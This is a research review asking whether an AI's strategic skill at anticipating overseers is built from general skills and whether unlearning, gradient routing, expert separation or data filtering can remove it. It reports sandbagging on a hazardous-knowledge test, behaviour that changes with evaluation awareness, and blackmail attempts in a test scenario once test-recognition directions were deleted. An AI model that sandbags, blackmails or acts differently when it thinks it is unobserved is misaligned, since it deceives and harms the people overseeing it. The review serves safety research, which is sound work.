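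Experiments that push a model along these directions have had mixed results. Nguyen and colleagues told Llama to do badly on purpose in a test of hazardous knowledge, which lowered its accuracy from 58.6 to 15.6 percent. Steering with their direction recovered less than 5 percent of the lost accuracy, whereas a line in the prompt about being in deployment recovered 83 percent. The model could use the information, but apparently not through that direction. Nayan and colleagues had more success by steering at several layers together, which changed behaviour on three tasks when random directions did not. They also compared their measures of detection, behaviour and control, and found that only one of 15 correlations was significant. Models that were better at spotting tests tended to behave less consistently when a request was reframed (ρ = −0.79). The other measures were only weakly related,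 which suggests that evaluation awareness is not a single ability.

The blackmail test is the clearest case in which recognizing a test changed the model's behavior. The words "fake" and "fictional" were active there too. When Gurnee and colleagues deleted the directions for these and related words, the share of responses in which Sonnet 4.5 called the situation a test fell from 71 to 3 percent, and blackmail attempts rose from none to 13 in 180. The model still refused in the great majority of cases, mostly on ethical grounds. This matters for the composition claim because deleting the recognition left the ability to plan intact. The researchers had removed something that influences when the model uses the skill, not the skill itself.

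### A planner kept apart from its dialogue model

Strategy can still be kept separate from a system's other abilities, as it was in CICERO, which Meta built in 2022 to play the board game Diplomacy. Diplomacy has seven players, who negotiate in private and then move simultaneously, and nothing obliges them to keep their promises. In 40 online games, CICERO's average score was 25.8 percent, more than double its human opponents' average of 12.4 percent.

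Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues (2022), in *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy*, gave CICERO a language model for dialogue and a separate planner. The planner decides which moves it wants CICERO and another player to make, and the dialogue model turns this list of moves into a message. To predict what player i will do, the planner assumes that the player maximises

Uᵢ = uᵢ(πᵢ, π₋ᵢ) − λ D_KL(πᵢ ‖ τᵢ)

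πᵢ is player i's policy (the probability of each possible action), π₋ᵢ is everyone else's, and uᵢ is player i's expected result. The last term is a penalty for departing from τᵢ, the policy predicted by a model trained on human games. Increasing λ moves the planner's predictions away from whatever serves the player best and toward typical human play. The planner then chooses the action with the best expected result against these predictions, with a slight preference for actions that fit the conversation.

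Before CICERO sends a message, it predicts how the players would respond to each candidate message and rejects those that would make its plan less valuable. In 62 percent of comparisons, experts preferred the message that passed this filter to the one that failed it.

CICERO's planner and dialogue model each work fairly well without the other. A version of the dialogue model wrote messages that fitted the state of the game 84 percent of the time without a plan, compared with 87 percent with one. *More Victories, Less Cooperation* (Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues, 2024) tested the planner by having copies of CICERO play each other in 180 games, with different limits on what they could say. The most useful kind of message gained a player 0.2 supply centers (the territories that decide the game) over random messages, a difference that could easily have been chance. Playing as France instead of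 Russia gained a player 2.8 supply centers. Against people, CICERO won nearly every game but was less persuasive than human players.

CICERO therefore separates strategy from conversation, but its strategy still depends on knowledge of people, because the planner's predictions start from a model of how humans play and what they mean by their messages. Bakhtin and colleagues report that an earlier agent, which learned only by playing against itself, did badly in games with several people because it had not learned their norms.

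The planner also handles false beliefs without a special mechanism. To predict what an enemy unaware of a planned attack will do, it uses the board and the messages CICERO has exchanged with that enemy, but not what CICERO told its allies. A general predictor with restricted information is enough here, which broadly fits the composition claim.

The separation was possible because the engineers built it in before training and because the planner only had to pass a list of legal moves to the dialogue model. The planner considered only how dialogue affected the current turn, not how a message might affect a relationship later in the game. An author writing for a referee can't choose from a list of legal moves, and a language model trained as a single network has no built-in boundary between a planner and the rest.

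## If the parts are shared, must removing the skill damage everything else?

For a model trained as a single network, unlike CICERO, the argument behind the removal claim has four premises and a conclusion:

1. A model performs social and strategic tasks with parts that it also uses for other tasks.
2. It has no parts that serve only social and strategic tasks.
3. Removing the skill means disabling at least one part on which the skill depends.
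4. Disabling a part harms every task that uses it.
5. Therefore, removing the skill harms the model's other abilities.

Premise 2 is the weak one. Evidence of sharing supports premise 1 but not premise 2, because a task may share nine of its ten parts with other tasks and still have one of its own that an engineer could disable. The router that Steele and colleagues found, which makes a model answer from a character's belief instead of from reality, may be such a part.

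How much two tasks share also depends on what counts as a part. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, looked for the circuits behind six tasks, including addition, simple logic and school science questions, in five models with two to four billion parameters. When they took attention heads and whole feed-forward modules as the parts, disabling a task's own circuit hurt performance only slightly more than disabling another task's circuit, by 0.7 percentage points with one method of finding circuits and 5.4 with another. When they took single neurons as the parts, the differences were 29.4 and 26.8 points. So the coarse analysis seems to support premise 2, while the single-neuron analysis of the same models contradicts it.

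Circuits for different tasks overlap partly because their components are large. In one Llama model, all six circuits shared 17 components, and 14 of these were whole feed-forward modules, each with thousands of neurons. *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models* (2023) found that two tasks in GPT-2 Medium shared 78 percent of their attention heads, which looked like evidence of a shared algorithm. But Li and Subramani found heavy overlap even between addition and science questions, so overlap at this level may mean only that every task needs those components.

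Addition was an exception even at the coarse level. Disabling the components that were in the addition circuit but not in the circuit it was compared with removed 95 percent of the models' accuracy on addition and 25 percent on the other tasks. None of the six tasks was social, so the study doesn't show whether social skill resembles addition in this respect.

### A worked example

Suppose that predicting a referee's objections takes three general parts and one specific part. Each general part works 95 percent of the time and the specific part works 90 percent of the time. If the parts fail independently and the task needs all four, it succeeds with probability

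0.95³ × 0.90 ≈ 0.77

A general task that needs only the three general parts succeeds with probability 0.95³, or about 0.86. An engineer could lower the social task's success rate to 26 percent in several ways.

| Change to the parts | Social task | General task |
|---|---|---|
| None | 77% | 86% |
| Specific part cut from 0.90 to 0.30 | 26% | 86% |
| One general part cut from 0.95 to about 0.32 | 26% | 29% |
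| All three general parts cut from 0.95 to about 0.66 | 26% | 29% |

Cutting the specific part doesn't lower the general task's success rate. If the engineer leaves that part alone, the social task's success rate is always 0.90 times the general task's, so the engineer can't do better than the last two rows. The removal claim is therefore correct for a model with no specific part and, in practice, for a model whose specific part nobody can find.

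Slight damage to a general part hurts long tasks more than short ones. If a task, whether a negotiation or a debugging session, uses the part 20 times and every use must succeed, lowering the part's success rate per use from 95 to 90 percent lowers the task's success rate from 36 to 12 percent. With only three uses, the task's success rate falls from 86 to 73 percent. Benchmarks made of short questions may therefore understate how much a removal harms long tasks. A removal can also look selective merely because the social test needed more steps than the comparison tests.

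Independence is a strong assumption. Backup components, or later steps that catch an earlier mistake, would make the losses smaller than these products imply. Research on how abilities develop gives some support for multiplying success rates. *An exactly solvable model for emergence and scaling laws* (Nam, Fonseca and colleagues, 2024) cites work by Okawa and colleagues in which an ability appears suddenly, although the skills it depends on improve smoothly, because the success rates of those skills multiply.

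The example also assumes that cutting the specific part leaves the general parts untouched, which crowding may prevent. *Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning* measures this damage in six models, each with 254 million parameters, that differed in how far training had separated biology from other subjects. At the same level of forgetting, the least-separated model lost about four times as much of its other knowledge as the best-separated models under two of the three unlearning methods. Under the third it lost about 1.3 times as much, a difference within the margin of error. The models lost more knowledge of medicine, chemistry and earth science, the subjects closest to biology, than of distant subjects. If skills behave like knowledge, removing social skill might do most harm to related abilities, such as following the plot of a novel.

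### Four targets for removal

An engineer trying to remove a model's skill at anticipating referees could target the general parts, the connection that combines them, the facts they work on, or the disposition to use them. The claim that removing the skill must damage everything else is plausible for only one of these targets.

An engineer who disables the general parts, such as the ability to keep two records apart or to compare two plans, should expect broad damage. *SCALPEL* (2026) describes attempts to remove 24 capabilities from a one-billion-parameter Llama model. Most removals raised the model's perplexity only moderately. Trying to remove general language generation raised it from 11.1 to 50.6 and lowered a score for overall capability from 0.497 to 0.415, although the model still succeeded at 77.8 percent of the generation task. According to the paper, such abilities rely on broad,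 shared circuitry and are harder to isolate.

The specific part in the worked example is the connection that applies those general parts to a referee. Without it, a model could still follow a proof, explain a theorem to a novice and compare two drafts, but it would not combine these abilities to predict an objection. Removing the connection should do little damage to other skills unless it is entangled with them.

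A model without the facts about how referees work would plan just as well but from worse information, and it could get many of those facts back from a single document in its prompt. Deleting the examples a model learned from may also remove less than expected. *Position* (2026), a paper on what "machine unlearning" should mean, uses the term "derived capability" for a competence that comes from training examples but extends beyond them, such as a reasoning skill learned from worked solutions. By the same logic, a model might still be able to bargain after the effects of every negotiation in its training data had been removed.

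The disposition is the readiness to use the skill at all. One of the two methods in *Effective Skill Unlearning through Intervention and Abstention* (2025) detects queries that call for an unwanted skill by their position in the model's internal space, and makes the model abstain. For most of the skills tested, performance on the unwanted skill dropped by over 80 percent, while performance on other skills and general knowledge dropped by less than 10 percent. The small loss on other skills and knowledge is unsurprising because the method leaves the unwanted ability in the network. The result is therefore weak evidence against the claim that removing a skill must damage everything else, though abstaining may be all an engineer needs in practice.

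Published results often leave it unclear what an intervention removed. In *Reveal and Release* (2025), unlearning reduced a model's score on a Python programming benchmark to zero but preserved its ability to solve mathematical word problems. Earlier research had found that coding and mathematics activate overlapping neurons, so this result seems to show that one skill can be removed without damaging another that shares its parts. But the model would also score zero if it had merely stopped answering in code. *Dissecting Language Models* (2024) raises this doubt about its own method, which prunes neurons to remove coding. The pruning might remove knowledge of programming, or only the ability to handle prompts in the usual format of coding questions. Relearning tests can help distinguish between these possibilities.

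### Rebuilding a missing connection in writing

Removing the connection looks like the best option because it leaves the general parts intact, but a capable model could rebuild the connection by reasoning in text. A model that no longer anticipates a referee automatically might still write down what the referee knows and what line 5 assumes, then notice the gap between them.

Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024), in *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, show how much better models can reason when they write out the intermediate step. They trained four models, including Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o, on invented facts such as "Russ is married to Hay" and "Hay was born in Showing", and kept the two facts in separate documents. The models recalled each fact perfectly, but they did no better than chance when they had to say immediately where Russ's spouse was born, even though the training included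 hundreds of worked examples about other couples. When they could write out the intermediate step, all four achieved good accuracy. In Llama, forcing the first fact into earlier layers than the second did not help, so the failure was probably not just due to the facts being stored in the wrong order.

These models had all the information and lacked only the link, which writing supplied. If an engineer removed a model's connection for anticipating overseers, the skill might return as soon as the model was allowed to reason in writing. One benefit is that the model would have to write out its thoughts about an overseer, and the overseer could read them.

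The benefit is less secure than the first experiment suggests. Llama could sometimes combine the two facts without writing anything when both appeared in the same training document or in the prompt. It could also do so, with about 20 percent accuracy, when it had learned one of the facts in its original training. Balesni and colleagues point out that a model reasoning about how its developers evaluate it may well have the relevant facts in its prompt. It might then not need to write anything down.

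It is also uncertain whether written reasoning helps with social tasks as much as with simple facts. *To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question* (Gong, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared nine models from 2024 and 2025 on three theory-of-mind benchmarks. Models trained to reason at length did better than their ordinary counterparts on one benchmark, worse on another, and had mixed results on the third, HiToM, which has deceptive characters and up to four levels of belief about belief. A moderate amount of reasoning did help on HiToM, where prompting ordinary models to think step by step raised accuracy from 66.5 to 72.3 percent for DeepSeek-V3 and from 52.5 to 64.7 percent for Qwen3-32B. More reasoning seemed to hurt, as the accuracy of OpenAI's o3 fell from 83.8 percent at its lowest effort setting to 69.3 percent at its highest.

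Gong and colleagues conclude that theory of mind requires abilities beyond those that serve mathematics and code. If so, general reasoning would be a poor substitute for a lost social connection. But some of the long answers may have failed because the model ran out of tokens, which could explain part of the result. Where they could, Gong and colleagues limited each answer to 2,048 tokens, roughly 8,000 characters of English, and DeepSeek-R1's errors on HiToM clustered between 8,000 and 10,000 characters. The smaller Qwen model's score rose from 48.1 to 70.6 percent when they stopped its reasoning after 1,500 tokens and made it answer, which fits this explanation.

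*Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks* (de Haan, van der Putten and van Duijn, 2026) is more positive. It found that reasoning models coped better with changes to the wording and details of theory-of-mind problems. It attributes this to finding the right solution more reliably and reports no sign of a new kind of social reasoning. But both studies measured what written reasoning adds to a model whose social skill is intact, while the reply is about a model that has lost it.

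### A task built from simpler tasks

The argument is hard to test on real language models because nobody knows in advance which skills depend on which. Michaud, Parker-Sartori and Tegmark (2025), in *On the creation of narrow AI*, avoided this problem by using an artificial task whose structure they chose. They asked when a network can be made strong in one area while lacking other skills, which is close to asking whether a skill can be removed.

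The task is to compute parity, which is whether the number of ones in a set of binary digits is odd or even. Each input contains 64 digits and four switches, and each switch corresponds to a different hidden set of four digits. When one switch is on, the network must output the parity of that set. When all four are on, it must output the parity of all 16 digits together. Learning the parity of 16 unknown digits directly is extremely hard. But a network that can already compute the four smaller parities only has to combine them, since the total number of ones is odd exactly when an odd number of the four sets have odd parity.

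Michaud and colleagues trained 40 networks on a mixture of the four simple tasks and the composite one, and 27 learned the composite task within two billion examples. None of the 40 networks trained on the composite task alone did so. Only a fifth of the examples in the mixture were composite, so the successful networks learned a narrow task by training mostly on other tasks.

Networks with two hidden layers learned faster than networks with one. This makes sense if the first layer computes the simple parities and the second combines them. But 19 of 40 networks with one hidden layer also learned the composite task from the mixture, so computing the two steps in separate hidden layers can't be the whole explanation.

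This is a clear case of a network learning a skill through simpler ones, and it makes the composition claim more plausible for skills with the same structure. It doesn't directly bear on the removal claim, because a network may not need the same things to keep a skill as it needed to learn it.

The removal experiments used two families of tasks, each made of three simple tasks and their composite. The two families shared no input digits. The researchers tried to keep one composite task and remove the other by pruning, which means permanently deleting neurons. They measured how much deleting each neuron changed the error on the task they wanted to keep, then pruned the neurons that mattered least. After they had pruned as much as they could while keeping the first task, a little retraining could often still restore part of the second. Some neurons mattered for both families, although the tasks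 didn't require them to share neurons.

The amount of entanglement varied greatly with the random seed, which sets a network's starting weights and other chance elements of its training. Pruning permanently removed the second task from some networks, but others, trained the same way on the same tasks, recovered much of it. One failed removal therefore does not show that the skill is inseparable from the rest.

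They could also reduce the entanglement afterwards. They trained the networks further on the task they wanted to keep, minimising

L + λ Σ_g √(Σ_{i∈g} θᵢ²)

where L is the error on that task, g is the group of weights belonging to one neuron, θᵢ is a weight in the group and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty for each neuron is proportional to the length of its weight vector. It keeps pushing at the same strength however small the weights become, so neurons that contribute little shrink to nothing while the useful ones survive. In the example they show in detail, they could then prune more neurons without losing the first task, and retraining did not bring back the second at any level of pruning.

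They moved on to a real language model, Llama-3.2-1B, and tried to make a smaller model that predicts Python code well. They compared three methods:

- training a small model from scratch
- distillation, in which a small model learns to imitate the predictions of a larger one, here Llama-3.1-8B
- pruning Llama-3.2-1B and retraining what remained on Python

For a given size and amount of data, pruning worked much better than the other two. But choosing the neurons carefully made little lasting difference. Models pruned at random were worse at first but caught up after a moderate amount of retraining. At one setting, the carefully pruned model had reached the original's error of about 1.3 when the randomly pruned one was at 1.301. If Llama had a distinct set of neurons for Python, deleting neurons at random should have done more lasting harm. Retraining may have hidden an initial difference,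 and Michaud and colleagues allow that a better way of choosing neurons might have shown one.

They did not test what else the pruned Llama models could do. The models may have lost everything except Python, or may have kept much of their ability to reason about people. The comparison therefore shows how to keep a skill in a smaller model, but provides little evidence about how to remove one.

A toy task can't settle whether social skill is a composite, because its designers decide which skills depend on which. Nam and colleagues studied a version of the parity task with no composites. In their equations, each skill develops on its own, at a rate set by how often it occurs in the data. The equations predicted fairly well when a small network would learn each skill, though Nam and colleagues acknowledge that the equations can't capture complex interactions among skills. Both studies describe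 their own tasks well, but neither shows which of the two tasks is more like anticipating an overseer. Michaud and colleagues call their task fairly contrived and note that many narrow systems, such as those that drive cars, do well without broad training.

Even in the toy setting, the researchers didn't test whether a network can lose a composite task and keep the simple tasks beneath it, which is what the removal claim is about. They removed one family of tasks and kept another. Testing the claim in their setup would mean making a network unable to report the parity of all the digits in a family while it still reports the parity of each set.

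## Can training make social skill removable?

In an ordinary language model, nobody decides which parameters handle which tasks, and the experiments on real models described so far used models of this kind. Engineers can also influence that arrangement during training. If they can confine social skill to its own parameters without making the model worse at other things, then the damage from removing it depends on how the model was trained, and the removal claim cannot hold for every network.

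### A model with a social expert

AlKhamissi, De Sabbata and colleagues (2025), in *Mixture of Cognitive Reasoners*, built models with a part intended for social reasoning. They started from small pretrained models, including versions of Llama 3.2 with one and three billion parameters. In place of each transformer block (one layer's attention heads and feed-forward module) they put four copies of it, which they call experts. One expert is for language, one for logic, one for social reasoning and one for knowledge of the world, after four networks in the human brain. In each layer, a small added network called a router sends each token to one of the four. (It has nothing to do with the router for beliefs that Steele and colleagues found.)

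The project's website, *Mixture of Cognitive Reasoners* (2026), describes three stages of training:

1. The researchers trained only the experts, on 3,055 worked examples, of which 1,028 were social. These included theory-of-mind stories and questions about irony, deceit and emotions. OpenAI's o1 model wrote out the reasoning for the social examples, and GPT-4o labelled each phrase with the expert that should learn from it.
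2. They froze the experts and trained the router on the same examples.
3. They trained the whole model on about 939,000 general instructions, with nothing to keep the experts apart. The experts kept their specialities anyway.

When AlKhamissi and colleagues disabled the logic expert, scores on two sets of mathematics problems fell sharply. Disabling the social expert raised those scores slightly, perhaps because the social expert had been interfering with the logic expert. Disabling the language expert worsened performance on most tasks.

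The effect on social tasks is much harder to judge. The ablations tested it with questions from MMLU and BBH, a collection of hard reasoning problems, rather than with a theory-of-mind benchmark. GPT-4o sorted the MMLU subjects and BBH tasks into four groups to match the experts. The losses on the social group appear only in charts. In the first version of the paper, this group included sociology, public relations, sarcasm, film recommendations and a puzzle about who is lying. Many sociology questions test textbook knowledge, and the puzzle about liars is an exercise in logic. In one of their models, AlKhamissi and colleagues found less clear effects on MMLU and BBH than on mathematics, and they suggest that this is because many of the questions draw on several domains. The smaller Llama version also could not fall far on MMLU, because it scored 31.2 percent with all its experts working and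 guessing would score about 25 percent.

Dividing the model into experts did not reduce its performance much. The table compares three versions of the larger Llama after further training on the same amount of data.

| Test | Ordinary model | Four experts with no assigned domains | Four experts with assigned domains |
|---|---|---|---|
| School word problems (GSM8K) | 58.0% | 51.6% | 57.2% |
| Harder mathematics (Minerva Math) | 14.4% | 12.3% | 13.0% |
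| Knowledge in 57 subjects (MMLU) | 48.6% | 45.2% | 45.4% |
| Hard reasoning (BBH) | 44.1% | 42.2% | 42.0% |

The version with assigned domains scored 0.8 to 3.2 points below the ordinary model, although it stores far more parameters. AlKhamissi and colleagues have not yet tried the design on larger models.

These results don't test the removal claim, because every expert starts as a complete copy of a block that already handled grammar, sums and stories about people. When someone disables an expert, the remaining ones process its tokens, according to the project's demonstration, the *Mixture of Cognitive Reasoner (MiCRo) Expert Routing Visualizer*. Even if the original Llama used exactly the same parts for social and mathematical reasoning, mathematics scores could survive the loss of the social expert, because three more copies of those parts remain. For the same reason, much of the social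 skill probably survives too. In the sample answers that AlKhamissi and colleagues print, the model without its social expert becomes more analytical and less empathetic. Its manner changes, but it may understand people as well as before.

A model can be made more "social" in this sense with little training or none. In *Cognitive Expert Language Models Better Align with the Corresponding Brain Systems*, Sourati, Wu and colleagues (2026) made six variants of each of three language models, including a social, a numerical and a spatial one. They did this either with an instruction in the prompt or with light fine-tuning that kept the model's prediction of general text close to its original level. They then used each variant's activations to predict brain activity in people listening to or reading text. In all 18 combinations of model, method and brain dataset, the variants tended to predict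 activity best in the brain regions that matched their domains, and the effect was significant in 12. A prompt doesn't change a model's parameters, so the unmodified models must already have had whatever the prompt brought out. If Llama also had it, then all four copies of each block had it too.

AlKhamissi and colleagues also tried a design in which the experts had separate feed-forward modules but shared each layer's attention heads. The experts specialised as intended in the smaller Llama, but not in the larger one or in another model with 1.7 billion parameters. Perhaps the shared heads handle so much of the computation for social tasks that the model gains little from a separate social pathway. This would fit the evidence that models track beliefs with attention heads. But the researchers used the training procedure they had developed for full copies, which may not suit this design.

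### Confining a capability to chosen parameters

*Gradient Routing* (Cloud et al., 2024) introduced a stricter approach that controls which parameters learn from which text. During training, the gradient gives the direction in which to change each parameter to reduce the model's error. Gradient routing blocks part of the gradient, depending on the text, so that unwanted text changes only the parameters set aside for it. Engineers can then delete those parameters.

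In *Beyond Data Filtering*, Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) developed a version called selective gradient masking. It reserves some attention heads and neurons in every layer for the unwanted subject and treats each text according to its label.

| Label | While the model predicts the text | While the model learns from it |
|---|---|---|
| Unwanted | All parameters take part | Only the reserved parameters change |
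| Safe | The reserved parameters are zero | Only the other parameters change |
| None, because the classifier is unsure | All parameters take part | Any parameter can change |

After training, the engineer permanently sets the reserved parameters to zero. Unwanted text that has no label still mostly changes the reserved parameters, probably because they already respond to text of that kind. The method therefore tolerates labelling errors better than a filter does. Shilov and colleagues trained a model with 64 million parameters on children's stories in English and Spanish, reserving one of every 32 attention heads and 64 of every 2,048 neurons for Spanish. Whenever some of the Spanish text lacked a label, gradient masking removed more of the model's Spanish than filtering did, but it also harmed the model's English more.

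They then trained a model with 254 million parameters on the English Wikipedia and confined biology. Gradient masking slowed the learning of other subjects by 6 percent. At any given level of performance on other subjects, the model with confined biology did worse on biology than models trained on filtered data. One filter deleted only the biology articles, and a stricter one also deleted medicine, chemistry and earth science. Filtering was probably less effective because articles on other subjects contain some biology, which a filter leaves in.

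When the model reads unwanted text, such as a biology article, all its parameters help to predict the next word, but only the reserved ones learn. The reserved parameters can therefore build on general machinery without duplicating it, while the general parameters learn to handle safe text without help from the reserved ones. If this worked for social skill, it would produce a specialised module that draws on general parts, or perhaps only a small remainder specific to social skill, even if ordinary training would have produced neither. Engineers could then delete it without doing much harm to the rest, so the removal claim would be false of this model even though the composition claim would be true.

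To try this, researchers would first have to label the training text. *Gradient Routing* says one must have an idea of what to localise before choosing which data trains which part of the model. One of its experiments treated each token according to how often it occurs in the unwanted text compared with the rest. This should work well for Spanish or biology, which have their own vocabularies. But a sentence like "The auditor only looks at invoices above 500 euros" consists of ordinary words, and so does a plan to split a large invoice into small ones. Counting words would probably pick out "believes" and "pretends" but miss most of the reasoning about auditors.

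### Moving knowledge out of a finished model

Gradient masking has to start at the beginning of training. GRAM, a modular design from 2026 for controlling access to capabilities, also requires training from scratch. Jin, Ma and colleagues (2026) cite it in *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control*, but their own method, REX, is meant to separate hazardous knowledge from a model that has already learned it. REX works on mixture-of-experts models, in which each layer has many feed-forward modules and a router chooses a few of them for each token.

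The experts in such models are seldom ready-made modules that an engineer could delete. *How Modular Is a Frontier Mixture-of-Experts?* (2026) put this to a pre-registered test, meaning that the researchers fixed their plan in advance. In Command A+, a model from Cohere with 218 billion parameters, most of the apparent modularity disappeared when they tested it by ablation. REX therefore adds new experts to hold the hazardous knowledge. To decide what to put in them, it calculates for each existing expert i

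Δᵢ = fᵢ(hazardous) − fᵢ(general)

where f is the share of tokens for which the router chooses that expert. For example, an expert that the router chooses for 60 percent of hazardous tokens and 58 percent of general ones scores only 0.02, while one that it chooses for 30 and 5 percent scores 0.25. REX copies the highest-scoring experts in each layer and weakens the originals. Like the brain localizer, the subtraction passes over whatever both kinds of text use equally.

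Jin and colleagues then train the model on both kinds of text. Hazardous text changes only the new experts, general text changes only the old ones, and the router learns to send each kind of text to the matching experts. They then delete the new experts and lightly apply RMU, an unlearning method that pushes the model's representations of hazardous text in a random direction, to what remains. In Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, deleting the new experts lowered accuracy on a test of hazardous biology by 48.4 percentage points and changed the MMLU score by less than 3 points. Removal also worked in two other models.

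The cleanup is necessary because some of the knowledge remains in the old experts and in parameters that REX never changes, including the attention heads. If models track beliefs mainly with attention heads, as the lookback studies suggest, REX would leave much of that ability in place. It would also leave general machinery unchanged, which helps avoid damaging other abilities but doesn't help remove the skill.

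### Filtering what the model reads

The most direct way to keep a model from learning something is to leave it out of the training text. O'Brien and colleagues did this for hazardous biology in *Deep Ignorance* (2025). According to Shilov and colleagues, the classifier proposed in *Deep Ignorance* finds 98 percent of the hazardous text, but only 44 percent of what it flags is hazardous, and it removes over 8 percent of the training data. However, filtering withstands later fine-tuning better than unlearning does.

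A filter for text about people would have to delete much more, including novels, plays, interviews, forum threads, and most history, biography, journalism and law. Social reasoning also appears in technical writing. Programmers leave comments to warn colleagues about likely mistakes, and good writers of mathematics textbooks anticipate where students will get stuck.

A rough calculation gives an idea of the scale. Taken at face value, the figures for the biology classifier imply that about 3.6 percent of the text was hazardous and that the filter wrongly deleted nearly 5 percent of the harmless text. Suppose a filter for text about people had the same error rates, and that such text makes up 40 percent of the training data. The 40 percent is a guess and depends on what counts as being about people.

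| | Hazardous biology | Text about people |
|---|---|---|
| Share of training text that the filter targets | 3.6% | 40% (assumed) |
| Share that the filter deletes | 8% | 42% |
| Targeted text it misses, per trillion tokens | 0.7 billion tokens | 8 billion tokens |

More than half of what the biology filter deletes is harmless, so a better classifier would save a lot of useful text. It would save very little in the second case, because nearly everything the filter deletes there is its target. The text that the filter misses is also a problem. In the Wikipedia experiment, models trained on filtered text caught up with an ordinary model after fewer than 100 million tokens of biology. Those were small models trained on concentrated biology, so the comparison is loose, but 8 billion tokens about people would probably teach a large model a good deal.

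If social skills are built from general reasoning skills, even a perfect filter on social training data might leave a model with most of what social skills require. Inventories and version histories would still give it practice in distinguishing an outdated record from the current state, and proofs and computer programs would give it practice in comparing plans. The filtered model would lack facts about people and the connection that applies its general skills to them.

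Any general loss of skill from such a filter would also be hard to interpret. A model trained on 42 percent less text might do worse at everything just because it had less training data, or because the filter removed facts that happen to appear in novels and news reports. A study that dropped fiction, dialogue or forum posts would therefore need a second model, trained with an equally large random sample of text removed. If the model without text about people did worse on mathematics and code than the second model, the missing text must have contributed something to those skills. This still wouldn't show that the finished model uses the same parts for social skill as for mathematics and code.

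### How quickly a removed ability returns

Shilov and colleagues compared how much training on biology text each of their models needed to predict such text as well as an ordinary model.

| How they had removed biology | Biology text needed to regain it |
|---|---|
| RMU, applied after training | 13 million tokens |
| Filter that deleted only biology | 85 million tokens |
| Gradient masking | 92 million tokens |
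| Filter that also deleted medicine, chemistry and earth science | 92 million tokens |

The filtered models were trained on almost no biology articles, so their figures show roughly how much text it takes to learn the subject for the first time. The model treated with RMU needed about a seventh as much text, so RMU had mostly suppressed its knowledge. Gradient masking did as well as the stricter filter. The model whose training data lacked only biology learned it slightly faster than the one whose data also lacked the neighbouring sciences. The difference is small, but we would expect it if related knowledge makes a subject easier to learn.

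This comparison matters more for social skill. If social skill is built from general reasoning skills, even a model that never had it might learn it quickly, so a model could relearn it quickly even after training had removed it completely. Checking for complete removal would therefore mean comparing the treated model with one that never learned the skill, and making that second model would require the enormous filter described above.

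REX also resisted relearning in a different test. Jin and colleagues fine-tuned their models on 250 million tokens of ordinary post-training data. Accuracy on hazardous biology rose from 44.1 to 78.3 percent in the model treated only with RMU, close to the original model's 83.2 percent. With REX, it rose from 32.4 to 42.8 percent. But in their procedure, the developer reattaches the removable experts before this fine-tuning and deletes them again afterwards, so those experts can absorb hazardous knowledge that would otherwise return to the rest of the model. The figures therefore seem to show that a developer can keep training a model safely, but they are weaker evidence that the released model would resist fine-tuning by an outsider who doesn't have those experts.

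Jin and colleagues also cite a 2024 study by Doshi and Stickland, in which fine-tuning on unrelated text restored knowledge that unlearning had removed. Fine-tuning data unrelated to social skill would be hard to find. Developers turn a pretrained model into an assistant by training it on conversations, which show what people ask for, what they leave unsaid and which answers satisfy them. If a developer removed social skill and then trained the model as an assistant, that training would also test whether the model relearns the skill.

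Relearning results so far are less informative for skills than for subjects. In the toy networks of Michaud and colleagues, retraining restored some of the pruned tasks but not others. The language models that abstained from using a skill or scored zero on Python may still have had the skill. A programming skill would be easier to test than a social one, because researchers can create a model for comparison by leaving most code out of its training text.

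These experiments removed Spanish, biology, knowledge of cyberattacks and programming, and none tried to remove strategic competence. The closest case is the social expert, whose training examples included deceit and false beliefs, but nobody measured whether the model could still predict how an overseer would respond with that expert disabled. The small general losses, such as 6 percent slower learning or a drop of less than 3 points on MMLU, therefore came from removing a subject or a language. They would help predict the effect of removing strategic competence only if researchers could first confine that competence to its own parameters.

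## What evidence would refute the argument?

The composition claim and the removal claim need different tests. The composition claim is about how a model works, so evidence against it has to come from studying the model's parts. The removal claim is that nobody can remove strategic competence from a language model without broad damage, so one clear case of somebody doing so would refute it. Researchers who tried this would need to decide in advance what counts as success.

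### Testing the composition claim

The composition claim is false if a model performs social and strategic tasks mainly with components that it doesn't need for matched tasks that don't involve reasoning about minds. To test this, researchers would first have to identify every component the model needs for a social task, including those that behave the same way whatever the answer is. The brain localizer and attribution patching miss these components because they only detect components whose activity differs between two inputs.

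One method that includes them starts with the whole network and replaces the activations of more and more components with their averages over unrelated text, stopping when the model begins to fail. The components left over are enough for the task. Backup components may make different runs end with different sets, so researchers would have to repeat the procedure several times. They would then do the same for the matched tasks, such as the question about the noon backup. If S is the set of components for the social task and N is the set for all the matched tasks together, the share specific to the social task is

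|S \ N| / |S|

where S \ N means the components in S that are not in N. This share needs a baseline. Suppose that 40 percent of the components for the question about Maya's belief play no part in the question about the backup. That sounds like a lot, but if a question about an old photograph differs from the backup question by 40 percent as well, the difference has nothing to do with minds.

The argument also depends on what the specific components do, which researchers could test by copying only those components' activations from one story into a second. If the model then gives the belief that fits the first story, the specific components hold the result of the inference, which counts against the composition claim. If the model only switches from reporting the belief to reporting the facts, as with the router that Steele and colleagues found, the specific components account for only a small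 part of the skill.

Neuropsychologists have a stricter standard than a single selective loss, called a double dissociation, in which damage to one part harms one ability and spares another, and damage to a different part does the reverse. A single loss can occur just because one task is harder. Mild damage to a model's attention might lower its score on hard belief questions from 70 to 50 percent and its score on easy photograph questions only from 98 to 95 percent, even if both depend on the same parts. Han and colleagues give an example of a double dissociation in Qwen2.5-32B. They asked the model how a rubber band left in a hot car would differ from one kept at room temperature. When they disabled its language neurons, it made grammatical errors but got the physics right. When they disabled its physical reasoning neurons, it wrote grammatical sentences but reached wrong conclusions.

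A double dissociation, in which social skill and general reasoning can each fail without the other, shows that each has some parts of its own. They may still share other parts, since two programs that use the same library can also fail separately. The result is evidence against the premise that social skill has no specific parts. To refute the claim that social skill is built from general reasoning, the specific parts would also have to account for most of social skill.

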